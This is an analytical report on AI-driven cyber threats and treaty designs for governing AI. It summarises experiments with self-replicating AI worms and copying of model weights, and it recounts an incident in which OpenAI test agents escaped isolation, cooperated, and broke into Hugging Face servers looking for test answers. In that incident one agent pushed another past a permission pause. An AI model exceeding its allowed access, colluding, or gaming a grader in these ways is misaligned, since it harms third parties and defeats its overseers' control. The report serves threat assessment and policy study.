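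To limit what such people can learn from foreigners, UN Resolution 2321, adopted in 2016, told states to suspend most scientific and technical cooperation with North Korea. Kim Kwang Hyok, who heads the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University, admitted in a 2025 interview that sanctions were a serious obstacle, but said his country was sending students, interns and researchers to Russia and other countries, according to The Moscow Times (2025). KBS World's *Bắc Triều Tiên cử các chuyên gia* links this to closer ties between the two countries since North Korea's military help in Ukraine. Russia voted for the resolution but now hosts the students, and as a permanent member of the Security Council it can veto any attempt to punish the breach.

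Much of what the students might learn is in published papers. 38 North also warns that foreign academics may breach sanctions without realising it when they work with North Koreans or meet them at conferences. Training a frontier model takes a large team with experience that papers do not fully convey, so keeping specialists out matters more for training a model than for running one. Kimsuky's operators could start with free programs designed for people who have never trained a model.

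## Judging the threat of an AI-driven attack on the internet

A group like Kimsuky could use a downloaded model and free software to attack one company after another. The greater fear is that an attacker, or an AI system that nobody controls, could "take over the internet", a phrase people use for very different outcomes.

An AI-driven attack on the internet can mean hijacking a huge number of devices. Criminals already do this on a large scale. The Kimwolf botnet included more than two million devices at its peak, most of them cheap television boxes. But the internet connects more than 20 billion devices, so Kimwolf included fewer than one in 10,000 of them.

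An attack on the internet can also mean disabling services that everyone else needs, such as a large cloud company or the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. An attacker might need only a few machines for this, if they were the right ones. In the most ambitious kind of attack, the attackers keep control of machines for months, retaking them as fast as the owners clean them. The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks with no central controls, so an attacker would have to do this nearly everywhere at once.

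The AI experiments of 2026 mostly concern hijacking devices. Evidence about disabled services comes mainly from worms that spread before modern AI. The evidence for lasting control is the weakest, because researchers have tested it only on small networks where nobody was fighting back.

### Experiments with self-spreading AI

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of exploits, pieces of code that each use a particular flaw to get into a machine. Once owners have fixed those flaws, the worm cannot spread further. An AI-driven worm can examine each machine and write an exploit for it, so an owner who fixes one flaw may still be open to attack through another.

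In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an AI-driven worm and released it in a sealed network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre chip. In 15 seven-day runs, with no human help after launch, it spread to an average of 20.4 machines, or 62 per cent of the network.

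Individual attacks often failed. The worm correctly identified a machine's weakness in 82 per cent of attempts, but its success rate for gaining administrator control was only 44 per cent. When an attack failed, the plan was usually sound but the model's code was faulty. Once it had control, the worm installed a working copy of itself 88 per cent of the time. It still reached most of the network because each new copy could retry machines where earlier copies had failed.

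The researchers also tested the worm on flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given the published information, the worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three extra machines. Owners are slow to install fixes. WannaCry spread through a flaw whose fix had been available for about two months. A worm that can use a flaw within days of its announcement would find many more machines still vulnerable.

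A well-defended company would be a much harder target. Every machine in the experiment had at least one planted flaw, and none had antivirus software, an active firewall or monitoring. The worm may also have spread faster than it would elsewhere, because the researchers gave it a shared pool of chips to run its model on. In a separate test, it set up its own model on a captured machine in 22 of 32 attempts. But the team deliberately left out features that would hide the worm, and a criminal would include them. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" for people who build defences.

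A month earlier, in May 2026, the Berkeley group Palisade Research had tested whether a model could break into a machine, copy a model's weights there and start a new working copy. A small open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen family, running on one data-centre chip, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts, while a larger Qwen model succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent, though it was copying Qwen's weights rather than its own. A successful copy could then attack another machine.

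These success rates matter more as the chain gets longer. If each copy has one try at making the next, an 81 per cent success rate per step gives a five-step chain about a 35 per cent chance of succeeding, while a 33 per cent rate gives it about a 0.4 per cent chance. Guan and colleagues' worm made up for a low success rate by trying again, which works only while nobody notices the failures.

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared Palisade's test machines to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring would make the results look far less frightening. The models' size is another obstacle, because copying hundreds of gigabytes across a monitored company network would probably look suspicious, according to experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Still,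 the field has moved quickly. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on 86 tasks in 2025 and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models could already do many of the steps involved.

### Small models on household devices

Guan and colleagues' worm needed data-centre chips to run its AI model, and those chips usually belong to organisations that monitor them. Anthropic's October 2026 study instead looked at cheap, unmonitored household devices as targets.

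The researchers bought 15 off-brand television boxes for about $55 each and ran a single model of about 25 billion parameters across all of them. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, or roughly one word every three seconds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A smaller model, with nine billion parameters, set up the software needed to run a model on eight of nine types of hardware.

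To test whether AI could spread between devices, the researchers built eight simulated Android devices without password protection. GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model that AISI had tested for cyber skills, reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. But it never copied itself, because it takes up more than a terabyte, far too much for a television box. Instead, it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model on each device. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reported that models small enough for household devices could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the whole sequence.

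Anthropic expects this gap to close soon, projecting from past progress that a model with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do the whole job by the end of 2026. Models may also improve with experience. In one test, the success rate rose from 45 per cent in the first generation to as much as 84 per cent later, as copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, according to Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns*.

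Even if it worked, a worm of this kind would give its owner little computing power. Anthropic estimated that a botnet the size of Kimwolf could run about 133,000 copies of the 25-billion-parameter model, each spread over 15 devices. The copies would be so slow that their combined output would match that of about 40 Nvidia H100 chips. Forty chips fit in five servers, which an attacker in a sanctuary could rent or smuggle in. The attacker would hijack millions of television boxes instead because the attack could then survive the loss of any one of them.

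### The Hugging Face incident

In these experiments, the AI attacked networks that researchers had built for it to attack. But in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of a real company, Hugging Face, without any human telling them to.

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. The most capable was a research model it did not plan to release. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran the test without some of the safeguards used in its public products. The agents were supposed to work separately, without internet access. But as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes, they turned a shared internal service into a message board, and from 8 July they also used it to reach the internet.

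The agents were looking for ways to pass the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks before the incident, and 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might have solutions. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers between 11 and 13 July, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. None of this improved their scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it.

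The agents cooperated without being told to. They divided up the work, shared stolen login details and sometimes called themselves a "swarm", though they also interfered with one another's work. One agent paused because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and the staff on call traced it to the test but advised that it need not stop. After the agents' activity brought down the shared service on 4 July, the security team closed off some of their access, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day, but the alert that led OpenAI to the break-in did not come until 19 July. By then Hugging Face had found and disclosed the intrusion. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability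 test* reports that Hugging Face said it had investigated largely with its own AI. OpenAI needed 11 days even though it was running the agents on its own machines, and a government watching from abroad would have much less information.

OpenAI began stopping the test runs and later quarantined the research model's weights. It could do this because the agents depended on its chips. The incident shows that cooperating agents can carry out a skilled break-in that nobody ordered, but it does not show that they can keep running without their developer.

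### What past worms add

Worms did great damage long before language models existed. The Morris worm of November 1988 infected thousands of computers within a day, about a tenth of those on the internet. Slammer, in January 2003, doubled about every 8.5 seconds in its first minute and reached about 90 per cent of vulnerable servers within ten minutes. It spread so fast because each copy only had to send out the same tiny piece of code. Slammer destroyed no files, but its traffic knocked out cash machines and disrupted an emergency call centre in the United States.

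Conficker, a worm that appeared in late 2008, infected millions of computers. Companies and the registries that manage website names worked together to stop its operators from sending it new instructions. Many machines stayed infected for years because their owners never cleaned them. Conficker shows that attackers can lose control of a worm even when the infection lasts for years.

The most costly worms were WannaCry and NotPetya, both in 2017. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) puts the damage at about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively. Both could have done more damage. WannaCry contained an accidental off switch that halted it after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers designed it to limit the damage to Ukraine, although it spread around the world. The paper estimates that worst-case versions could have cost around $100 billion.

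Both worms used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed and that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Halstead and Righetti call these "elite exploits". They work against widely used software, give the attacker extensive control and need no mistake by the user. Halstead and Righetti think the main obstacle to another worm on this scale is developing such exploits. They doubt that a lack of willing attackers would prevent one, since individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when doing so was easier.

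In 2025, Halstead and Righetti surveyed security experts and skilled forecasters, with only 17 to 21 people taking part in each round. Respondents were asked to suppose that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit in three months. Under that assumption, their median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti treat the answers as order-of-magnitude estimates. The median expert expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models became much better at developing exploits in 2026. They also find it hard to rule out that an open-weight model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, without safeguards, would already give hackers that much help. Given the lag between closed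 and open models, such a model could be only months away.

The worm that Guan and colleagues built got around this obstacle by using many ordinary weaknesses instead of one exceptional exploit, but this made it far slower. It took a week to reach 20 machines, whereas Slammer infected most of its targets in minutes. For the next few years, a sudden worldwide disruption may therefore be more likely to come from a conventional worm carrying an exploit that AI helped to find. An AI-driven worm would be better suited to a long campaign against machines with different weaknesses.

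### A simple model of growth

How far a worm gets depends on how fast it spreads and how fast people clean infected machines. Suppose that each infected machine infects one more every day, so that the total doubles, and that owners then clean a fixed share of all infected machines. Starting from one machine, the total is:

infected machines after t days = [2 × (1 − share cleaned each day)]^t

If infections double each day and no machines are cleaned, one infected machine becomes 2^21, or about two million, in 21 days, which is the size of the Kimwolf botnet. If owners clean a third of the infected machines each day, the total grows by a factor of 2 × 2/3, or 1.33, per day and takes about 51 days to reach two million. If they clean half each day, the total stays constant.

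| Share cleaned each day | Daily growth factor | Days from one machine to about two million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 21 |
| A quarter | 1.5 | 36 |
| A third | 1.33 | 51 |
| 40 per cent | 1.2 | 80 |
| Half | 1 | No growth |

Extra cleaning gains the most time near the point where growth stops. Raising the share cleaned from zero to a quarter gains 15 days, while raising it from a third to 40 per cent gains 29.

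Delay makes the worm harder to remove. If defenders take 11 days to notice it, as OpenAI did with its agents, it will already have infected 2,048 machines. Cleaning two-thirds of the infected machines each day would then remove it in about 19 days. If they take 21 days to notice, cleaning at the same rate would take about 36 days. They would have to clean about 2.8 million machines on the first day, because the worm doubles again before they start.

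A slower worm is easier to contain. Anthropic estimated that a model running on television boxes would need between 28 and 150 hours to set itself up on a new device, depending on the model. If infections doubled in that time, owners could stop the growth by cleaning about 45 per cent of infected devices a day in the fastest case and about 10 per cent in the slowest. Slammer infections doubled in seconds, so people could not have cleaned machines quickly enough, and only automatic blocking would have helped.

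Hardly anyone removes malware from a television box. The security expert Bruce Schneier told Scripps News that many cheap devices can't be fixed once someone finds a flaw, and that a home router has to be thrown away rather than patched. A worm that takes days to double the number of devices it infects could therefore keep spreading through household devices, but it would fail on company servers whose owners respond within a day.

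Tom's Hardware calculated that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work by AI agents, even at 28 hours per device. But the number of agents would grow along with the infection. If every infected device could run its own agent, the number of infected devices could double every 28 hours and pass two million in less than 25 days, after 21 doublings. Spreading would be harder for the larger model, which needed 15 machines to run one copy and so would have to capture 15 more before it could run a second.

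Unlike the model, real networks have a limited supply of vulnerable machines, and a worm infects the easiest ones first. Guan and colleagues saw their worm grow roughly linearly, then slow as the remaining machines became harder to infect. If it had doubled every day, it would have filled its network in just over five days. On the real internet, firewalls also divide machines into groups, so a worm may spread quickly inside one company and then stall until it finds a way into the next.

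The cleaning rate changes too. It is close to zero until somebody discovers the worm, then usually rises quickly once security companies tell one another what to look for. An AI-driven worm is harder to recognise because it can attack each machine differently. But it has to move an AI model of several gigabytes onto some of the machines, which leaves a noticeable trace in network traffic, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. If owners remove the worm without fixing the weakness, the machine can be infected again the same day. The infection model is therefore better for comparing responses than for predicting how many machines a real worm would reach.

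### When agents could run a whole campaign

An attack that lasts for months against organisations that fight back is much harder than a worm, which only has to spread. Researchers use the term "highly autonomous cyber-capable agent" for an AI system that could carry out such an attack without human supervision. A March 2026 report on these agents sets the minimum capability at what ten experienced hackers could do in several months with up to $1 million, roughly the level of a major ransomware gang.

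Besides breaking into well-defended networks, an agent of this kind working on its own would have to keep its machines running, coordinate its copies, obtain money and compute, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt to what defenders do. Human operators could do some of this for it.

The report estimates that such agents could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It measures progress by the length of task that AI can complete half the time, counted in the hours that a human expert would need. As a rough target it takes a month of expert work, or about 192 hours. It then makes two calculations:

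- In software engineering, the evaluation group METR found that the best model of December 2025 could handle tasks of 6 hours 34 minutes. Reaching 192 hours takes about 4.9 doublings. At seven months each, that gives late 2028.
- In cyber tasks, AISI measured 1 hour 20 minutes in about mid-2025. Reaching 192 hours takes about 7.2 doublings. At eight months each, that gives the second quarter of 2030.

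The dates depend heavily on the assumed pace. According to the same report, the best agents handled tasks of about 11 minutes in June 2024 and 6 hours 34 minutes in February 2026. Task length therefore doubled just over five times in 20 months, or about once every four months. If progress in both areas continued at that speed, both calculations would give a date in the second half of 2027.

The dates also depend on how reliable the agent has to be. An attacker may get only one chance at a critical step, and an agent that fails half the time would probably give itself away. At an 80 per cent success rate, the December 2025 model could handle only 55-minute tasks. If that length doubled every seven months, the slower pace, an agent would reach a month of work in about mid-2030. If a campaign needed six months of expert work instead of one, the original dates would move to between 2030 and early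 2032. The tests do not cover some of the necessary skills, such as staying hidden for months, so progress on them could be slower.

Later events suggest that agents are gaining the ability to break into systems ahead of this schedule. At Hugging Face, agents found new flaws, shared what they learned and changed their approach when OpenAI blocked them. Guan and colleagues' worm used captured machines to keep itself running, with a model much weaker than the best of 2026. The evidence that agents can avoid detection is weaker. OpenAI's agents set off alarms and crashed the service they depended on, and Guan and colleagues did not try to hide their worm. No one has shown an agent that can earn enough to cover its own costs for months, though Anthropic raises the possibility that one could sell its services on freelance websites.

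A government should therefore plan for partly autonomous attacks well before 2028, with human operators doing what the AI agents cannot. The case for expecting a fully independent agent by then is much weaker, because no public test has yet pitted one against defenders trying to remove it.

### What a sanctuary adds

The importance of the host state depends on where the AI runs and whether anyone controls it.

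In the most familiar case, people in the sanctuary direct the attack. They choose the targets, run the model on servers they own or rent (a few would be enough), and send instructions to hijacked machines abroad. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineering professor quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), considers human attackers who use AI the biggest current threat. The sanctuary gives such attackers safety from arrest, a place for their chips, and time to try again after a failure.

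In this case, the host state can do more than anyone else. If it arrests the operators and seizes the servers, the attack loses its direction and most of its AI at once. The hijacked machines abroad remain infected, as Conficker's did, and another group may take them over, but they receive no new plans.

In another case, the attackers launch an AI-driven worm that runs on hijacked machines. They need the sanctuary mainly while they build and test the worm, and afterwards to avoid arrest. Once the worm carries its own model, it no longer needs their servers. In the design that Guan and colleagues tested, the surviving copies shared out the work when some machines went offline, and they could reinfect machines that owners had cleaned.

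If such a worm worked outside the laboratory, most of the infected machines would be in the victims' own countries, and the host state could not clean them. If the number of infected machines doubled daily and nobody cleaned any, a coalition that spent three weeks persuading the host state to act could find two million infected by the end. The host state's help would still be useful, because the people who built the worm may know how to recognise it or may have built in a way to stop it. But NotPetya's makers could not keep their worm inside Ukraine, and the maker of an AI-driven worm may have even less control, because the worm selects its own methods of attack. In the experiments, Guan and colleagues' worm sometimes rewrote its own code.

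The last case is an attack by agents that have escaped from their operators, as happened at Hugging Face. Such an attack can begin in any country with capable AI, including coalition members. A state could also lose control of agents it uses for its own attacks, so an attack that began under human direction could continue without it.

OpenAI could stop its agents because they ran on its chips. Agents that had copied their model elsewhere would need other computers to run on. A sanctuary could host them unintentionally, if its data centres don't check their customers or its officials don't answer foreign requests. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warned in Futurism that an AI able to copy itself to thousands of computers around the world could soon be impossible to shut down. His warning goes further than the experiments so far, in which the target machines had few or no defences. If it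 happened, closing one sanctuary would remove only the copies there, and there would be no operator to arrest or for the host state to bargain with.

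## Persuading a state to join, and making refusal costly

A host state can do little once an attack has spread, so a coalition would do better to bring it under common rules beforehand, while its officials can still check who is renting the data centres. Until the state joins, it also makes the agreement harder for everyone else to keep.

### How outsiders weaken an agreement

Much of the thinking on how to get states to join comes from people who want a far stricter agreement than any government has proposed. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to halt work towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. Most of the problems it expects from states that stay out would also affect a milder agreement on testing and registration.

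A few people can take AI research abroad with them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000. It also cites David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, who would trust fewer than 150 people with the budget for a frontier model. If even ten of those people moved to a state without AI rules, they could transform its AI programme.

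Such researchers' discoveries can then make the members' rules obsolete. Many proposed rules apply only to training runs above a certain number of operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips would take about two years to complete 10^24 operations. After three years, the same ability would need a 27th as many operations, which the sixteen chips could complete in about 27 days. Outsiders can cause this progress by publishing their methods, even if every member follows the rules.

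Companies that follow the rules pay for tests, records and inspections, while their competitors abroad do not. The companies that pay will ask their governments for weaker rules, and companies in undecided states will lobby against joining.

Members also begin to suspect one another. A government could pay a laboratory in an outside state to do what it has promised not to do at home, and the other members would have no right to inspect it. An outsider that catches up might also give members a legal reason to leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, thinks this is a likely way for a member to invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which allows withdrawal after a fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances.

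Members must also monitor every state that hasn't joined, which takes satellites, customs work and spies. This costs the most when the agreement is new, because there are many states to watch and few members to share the expense. The burden is heaviest for small countries, so the MIRI team wants the large founding members to pay for most of the early monitoring.

### The joining condition

A state has reason to join when:

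benefits of access + penalties avoided > costs of compliance + advantage given up

Suppose a state exports $120 billion worth of goods a year to the coalition. Joining would give it access to the coalition's chips and AI services, worth $6 billion a year. But compliance would cost it $1 billion a year, and it would lose another $8 billion, mostly from data-centre customers who come because nobody checks them. Access alone would therefore not persuade it to join. If the coalition put a 3 per cent tariff on its goods, staying out would cost it $3.6 billion a year, and joining would leave it $0.6 billion better off than refusing. Any tariff above 2.5 per cent would be enough.

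A hypothetical state already under heavy sanctions exports $2 billion of goods a year. The coalition buys only $0.1 billion of that, and a large neighbour buys the rest. The state earns $1.5 billion from online theft, which the rules would forbid.

| Billions of dollars a year | Trading state | Sanctioned state |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits of access | 6 | 0.3 |
| Penalties avoided | 3.6 (3 per cent tariff) | 0.1 (total ban on its goods) |
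| Costs of compliance | 1 | 0.2 |
| Advantage given up | 8 | 1.5 |
| Gain from joining | 0.6 | −1.3 |

A total ban on the second state's goods achieves less than a small tariff on the first, because earlier sanctions have already destroyed most of the trade that a new penalty could threaten. If the neighbour joined the ban, the penalty would rise to $2 billion and the second state would gain $0.6 billion by accepting the AI rules. Alternatively, the coalition could offer to lift the old sanctions. If that were worth $1.5 billion a year, the state would gain $0.2 billion by accepting the rules. But governments imposed those sanctions because of other problems, such as nuclear tests, and would lose leverage over those problems by lifting them.

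Threats and promises influence a state only as far as it believes them. If the trading state sees an even chance that the coalition will never impose the tariff, the expected penalty falls to $1.8 billion and the state stays out. If the coalition grew until its members bought 90 per cent of the state's exports, the same tariff would cost the state $5.4 billion. But its data centres would also earn more, because customers who wanted no checks would have fewer alternatives.

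No incentive will persuade some states to join. A ruler who thinks foreign inspectors would endanger his hold on power will not admit them in exchange for cheaper chips.

### The nuclear bargain

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their nuclear sites. In return they can buy civil nuclear technology, which suppliers must not sell to them unless they accept inspections. The treaty has 191 parties. Scher and colleagues note that it generally gets credit for keeping the number of nuclear states low, though India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and all built weapons. India was important enough that in 2008 the main supplier countries exempted it from their central export restriction, which gave it much of the access without joining.

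North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. When the IAEA demanded to inspect two suspicious sites in 1993, the government announced that it would leave, then suspended its withdrawal one day before the three-month notice period ended. In 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and two power reactors in return for freezing its nuclear programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea left with one day's notice, arguing that it had already served the rest of the notice period in 1993, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The UN does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but this has made no practical difference. The government valued the bomb more than anything other states were willing to offer or take away.

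Iran stayed in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and broke its rules. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an Iranian opposition group exposed the country's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Years of sanctions led to the 2015 deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA found that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its sanctions, and Iran then reduced its compliance step by step. Any state offered sanctions relief for joining an AI agreement now has to allow for the chance that the next American president will cancel the relief.

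### Ozone, dirty money and the climate

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the best example of penalties on non-members. Members had to stop buying the chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop selling to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-member that could show it was following the rules was exempt from these restrictions.

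In 1990 the members of the Montreal Protocol added a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals. It had up to $240 million for the first three years, of which $80 million depended on China and India joining. China joined in 1991, and India and South Korea followed in 1992. By 2009 every state had ratified the protocol. It is hard to say how much its limits on trade with non-members contributed, because states joined before anyone had to carry out the threat, and the money arrived at about the same time. The problem was also easier than AI because a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell the substitutes.

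A penalty can work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the leading industrial countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and publishes two lists of countries that fall short. It cannot fine anyone, but banks respond to the lists by checking customers from those countries more closely or dropping them. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being on the milder "grey list" cut the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6 per cent of its GDP. The United Arab Emirates went on that list in 2022, stepped up its prosecutions and came off in 2024.

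A coalition could copy the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, to put pressure on small states that rent out data centres. It could publish a list of countries whose authorities ignore reports of attacks, and chip sellers, insurers and cloud customers would then apply most of the pressure. But years on FATF's blacklist have not stopped North Korea from stealing cryptocurrency, which it does outside the banking system. FATF has also been more lenient with powerful states. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023, but through 2025 it kept Russia off both its blacklist and its grey list despite repeated Ukrainian requests.

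The economist William Nordhaus proposed a more general penalty in 2015. Members of his "climate club" would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and put the same small tariff on all goods from non-members, so customs officers would not have to work out how much carbon went into each product. An AI coalition could also put a uniform tariff on non-members' goods, without finding out which were made with unregulated AI. In Nordhaus's model, no large club was stable without penalties, because each country did better by letting others pay. Tariffs of a few per cent brought nearly everyone in when the carbon price was $25 a ton, but at $100 a ton even a 10 per cent tariff did not, because compliance had become too expensive.

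No group of countries has tried the full scheme. The G7 launched the Climate Club in 2022 but left out the tariffs. A blanket tariff would also conflict with world trade rules, which require a state to offer its trading partners equal terms unless an exception applies.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues have drafted a complete treaty, with the most detailed provisions on non-member states that anyone has proposed for AI. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council, and a technical body would run inspections. Members would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and allow those above 10^22 only with approval and monitoring. Within 120 days, they would have to move every group of chips with more combined computing power than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

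Members could keep using AI chips under supervision. Under Article VI, they would normally approve chip sales to one another and refuse sales to outsiders, who would lose their supply. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the Council's unanimous consent, even between members, because a state could join, build up an industry and then leave.

The same article also restricts sales of ordinary modern chips, which may be the heaviest penalty in the text. Members could sell these chips to an outsider only if the technical body authorised and tracked the sale. The draft defines them as chips made with 28-nanometre or finer technology, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. If the technical body used this power strictly, the penalty would affect far more than AI and hurt the trading state much more than a 3 per cent tariff. It would also hurt the members' own exporters, who would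 press for exemptions.

Outsiders could still rent monitored chips in member countries at first, though Scher and colleagues suggest that members could end this too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes banning imports of AI services from non-member states. It proposes giving states that join access to the coalition's computing clusters, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries.

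**Citizens abroad.** Article VIII forbids members to help prohibited research through money, teaching, publication, equipment or hosting. The MIRI team reads this as binding people wherever they go, so that a researcher who moved to a non-member state would still risk arrest. But the article places the duty on governments, so each member would have to pass a law covering its citizens' work abroad, and could enforce it only when they came home or entered a country willing to hand them over. The draft also offers asylum to people who reveal secret projects, and the team wants members to fund safer jobs for former AI developers. From 1994 an international centre did something similar for former Soviet weapons scientists, funding peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

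Article XII lets members take protective actions against any state, inside or outside the agreement, if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project through cyber operations, seize chips or destroy equipment by military force. The acting state would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping. It could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Council would review each action afterwards.

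Under the consent rule, these promises would bind only the members, and the UN Charter would still protect an outsider from the use of force. The draft appeals to the right of self-defence, but that right normally requires an armed attack, and many states deny that it covers a danger still years away. An outsider with nuclear weapons could also treat a strike on its data centres as the start of a war.

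Leaving would also be hard. A member would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. Finke recommends only four months' notice, because an outsider might build a frontier data centre in about that time and members would want to be free to respond. A long notice period keeps nervous members from leaving suddenly, but it also gives cautious governments another reason not to join.

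The draft would do much less about cyberattacks. It limits the training of new models, but Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public. Attackers also need only small clusters, which would stay below the draft's chip limit.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024) proposes a narrower bargain in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. A new international agency would check whether each state regulates its most advanced AI properly, and only states that passed could import large quantities of the newest AI chips. His main worry is the "compute haven", a state that attracts AI developers by having no rules, much as a tax haven attracts money.

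| | MIRI's draft | Secure Chips Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop progress towards superintelligence | Keep frontier training safe and supervised |
| States it needs first | United States and China | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands, Japan, South Korea |
| What outsiders lose | AI chips, chip-making equipment, free trade in other modern chips | Large quantities of the newest AI chips |
| Very large training runs | Forbidden | Allowed under approved national rules |
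| Force against outsiders | As a last resort | Not part of the proposal |

Belfield's penalty, refusing the newest AI chips to states that have not joined, would affect very little ordinary trade. He estimates that these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips. The penalty would also stay effective over time, because a company that cannot buy each new generation soon falls behind. His plan starts with a register of chips and audits of their owners, and later adds security features inside the chips. Members would impose the penalty only in the last phase.

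This would suit a small state whose income depends on data centres, since its tenants want new hardware every few years. It would do little to stop attackers, who can run a downloaded model on old chips. Belfield also wrote when the United States was tightening its export controls, and he expected that to continue. The United States has since relaxed some of them, and a state that can buy chips anyway has less reason to accept inspections.

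### When the leading powers refuse

Both plans need the United States, which currently rejects international control of AI. McBride and Thierer agree with that position. They argue that illiberal states will never consider themselves bound by an agreement, so it would restrain only the states that keep their word.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty does not exist, so they suggest starting with steps that require little sacrifice. In the first stage, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or election systems. Later they would set up secure channels between officials and tell each other about large training runs in advance. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles the proposed secure channels, though neither government has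 announced a similar promise about cyberattacks.

A coalition without the United States could still offer or withhold access to its own market and publish a list of uncooperative states, as the FATF does. It could not credibly threaten to cut off chips, because American companies design most of them.

### When members cheat

Dodge and Hochberg consider inspection close to hopeless because the same model can draft a legal document or a fraudulent email without changing anything an inspector could count. Their view has some historical support. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then ran a secret programme with more than 50,000 staff, as Wasil and colleagues describe. The world learned the programme's true size only when two of its scientists defected.

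That treaty had no inspections, but the AI proposals include hardware inspections. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s from their size and power use. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Inspectors could therefore catch a government that was secretly training a very large model, but not one that was lending a few servers to hackers.

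Dodge and Hochberg would drop treaties and have the United States deny China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as much of the technology as possible, including rented chips. They cite estimates that US control over key supplies could last five to ten years. But their own examples show that denial also depends on other governments to enforce it. Servers full of restricted chips, for instance, passed through Singapore under false declarations. Denial alone also gives the target states no reason to change, because they gain nothing by behaving better.

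### The charge of a cartel

Poorer states may see any of these plans as a way for rich ones to keep a valuable technology for themselves. Belfield acknowledges that critics make the same complaint about the NPT, which let five states keep their nuclear weapons. MIRI's draft is especially open to this charge because its Council would begin with two members and could amend the treaty by itself under Article XIV. The rules could therefore change after a country joined, without that country having voted on them.

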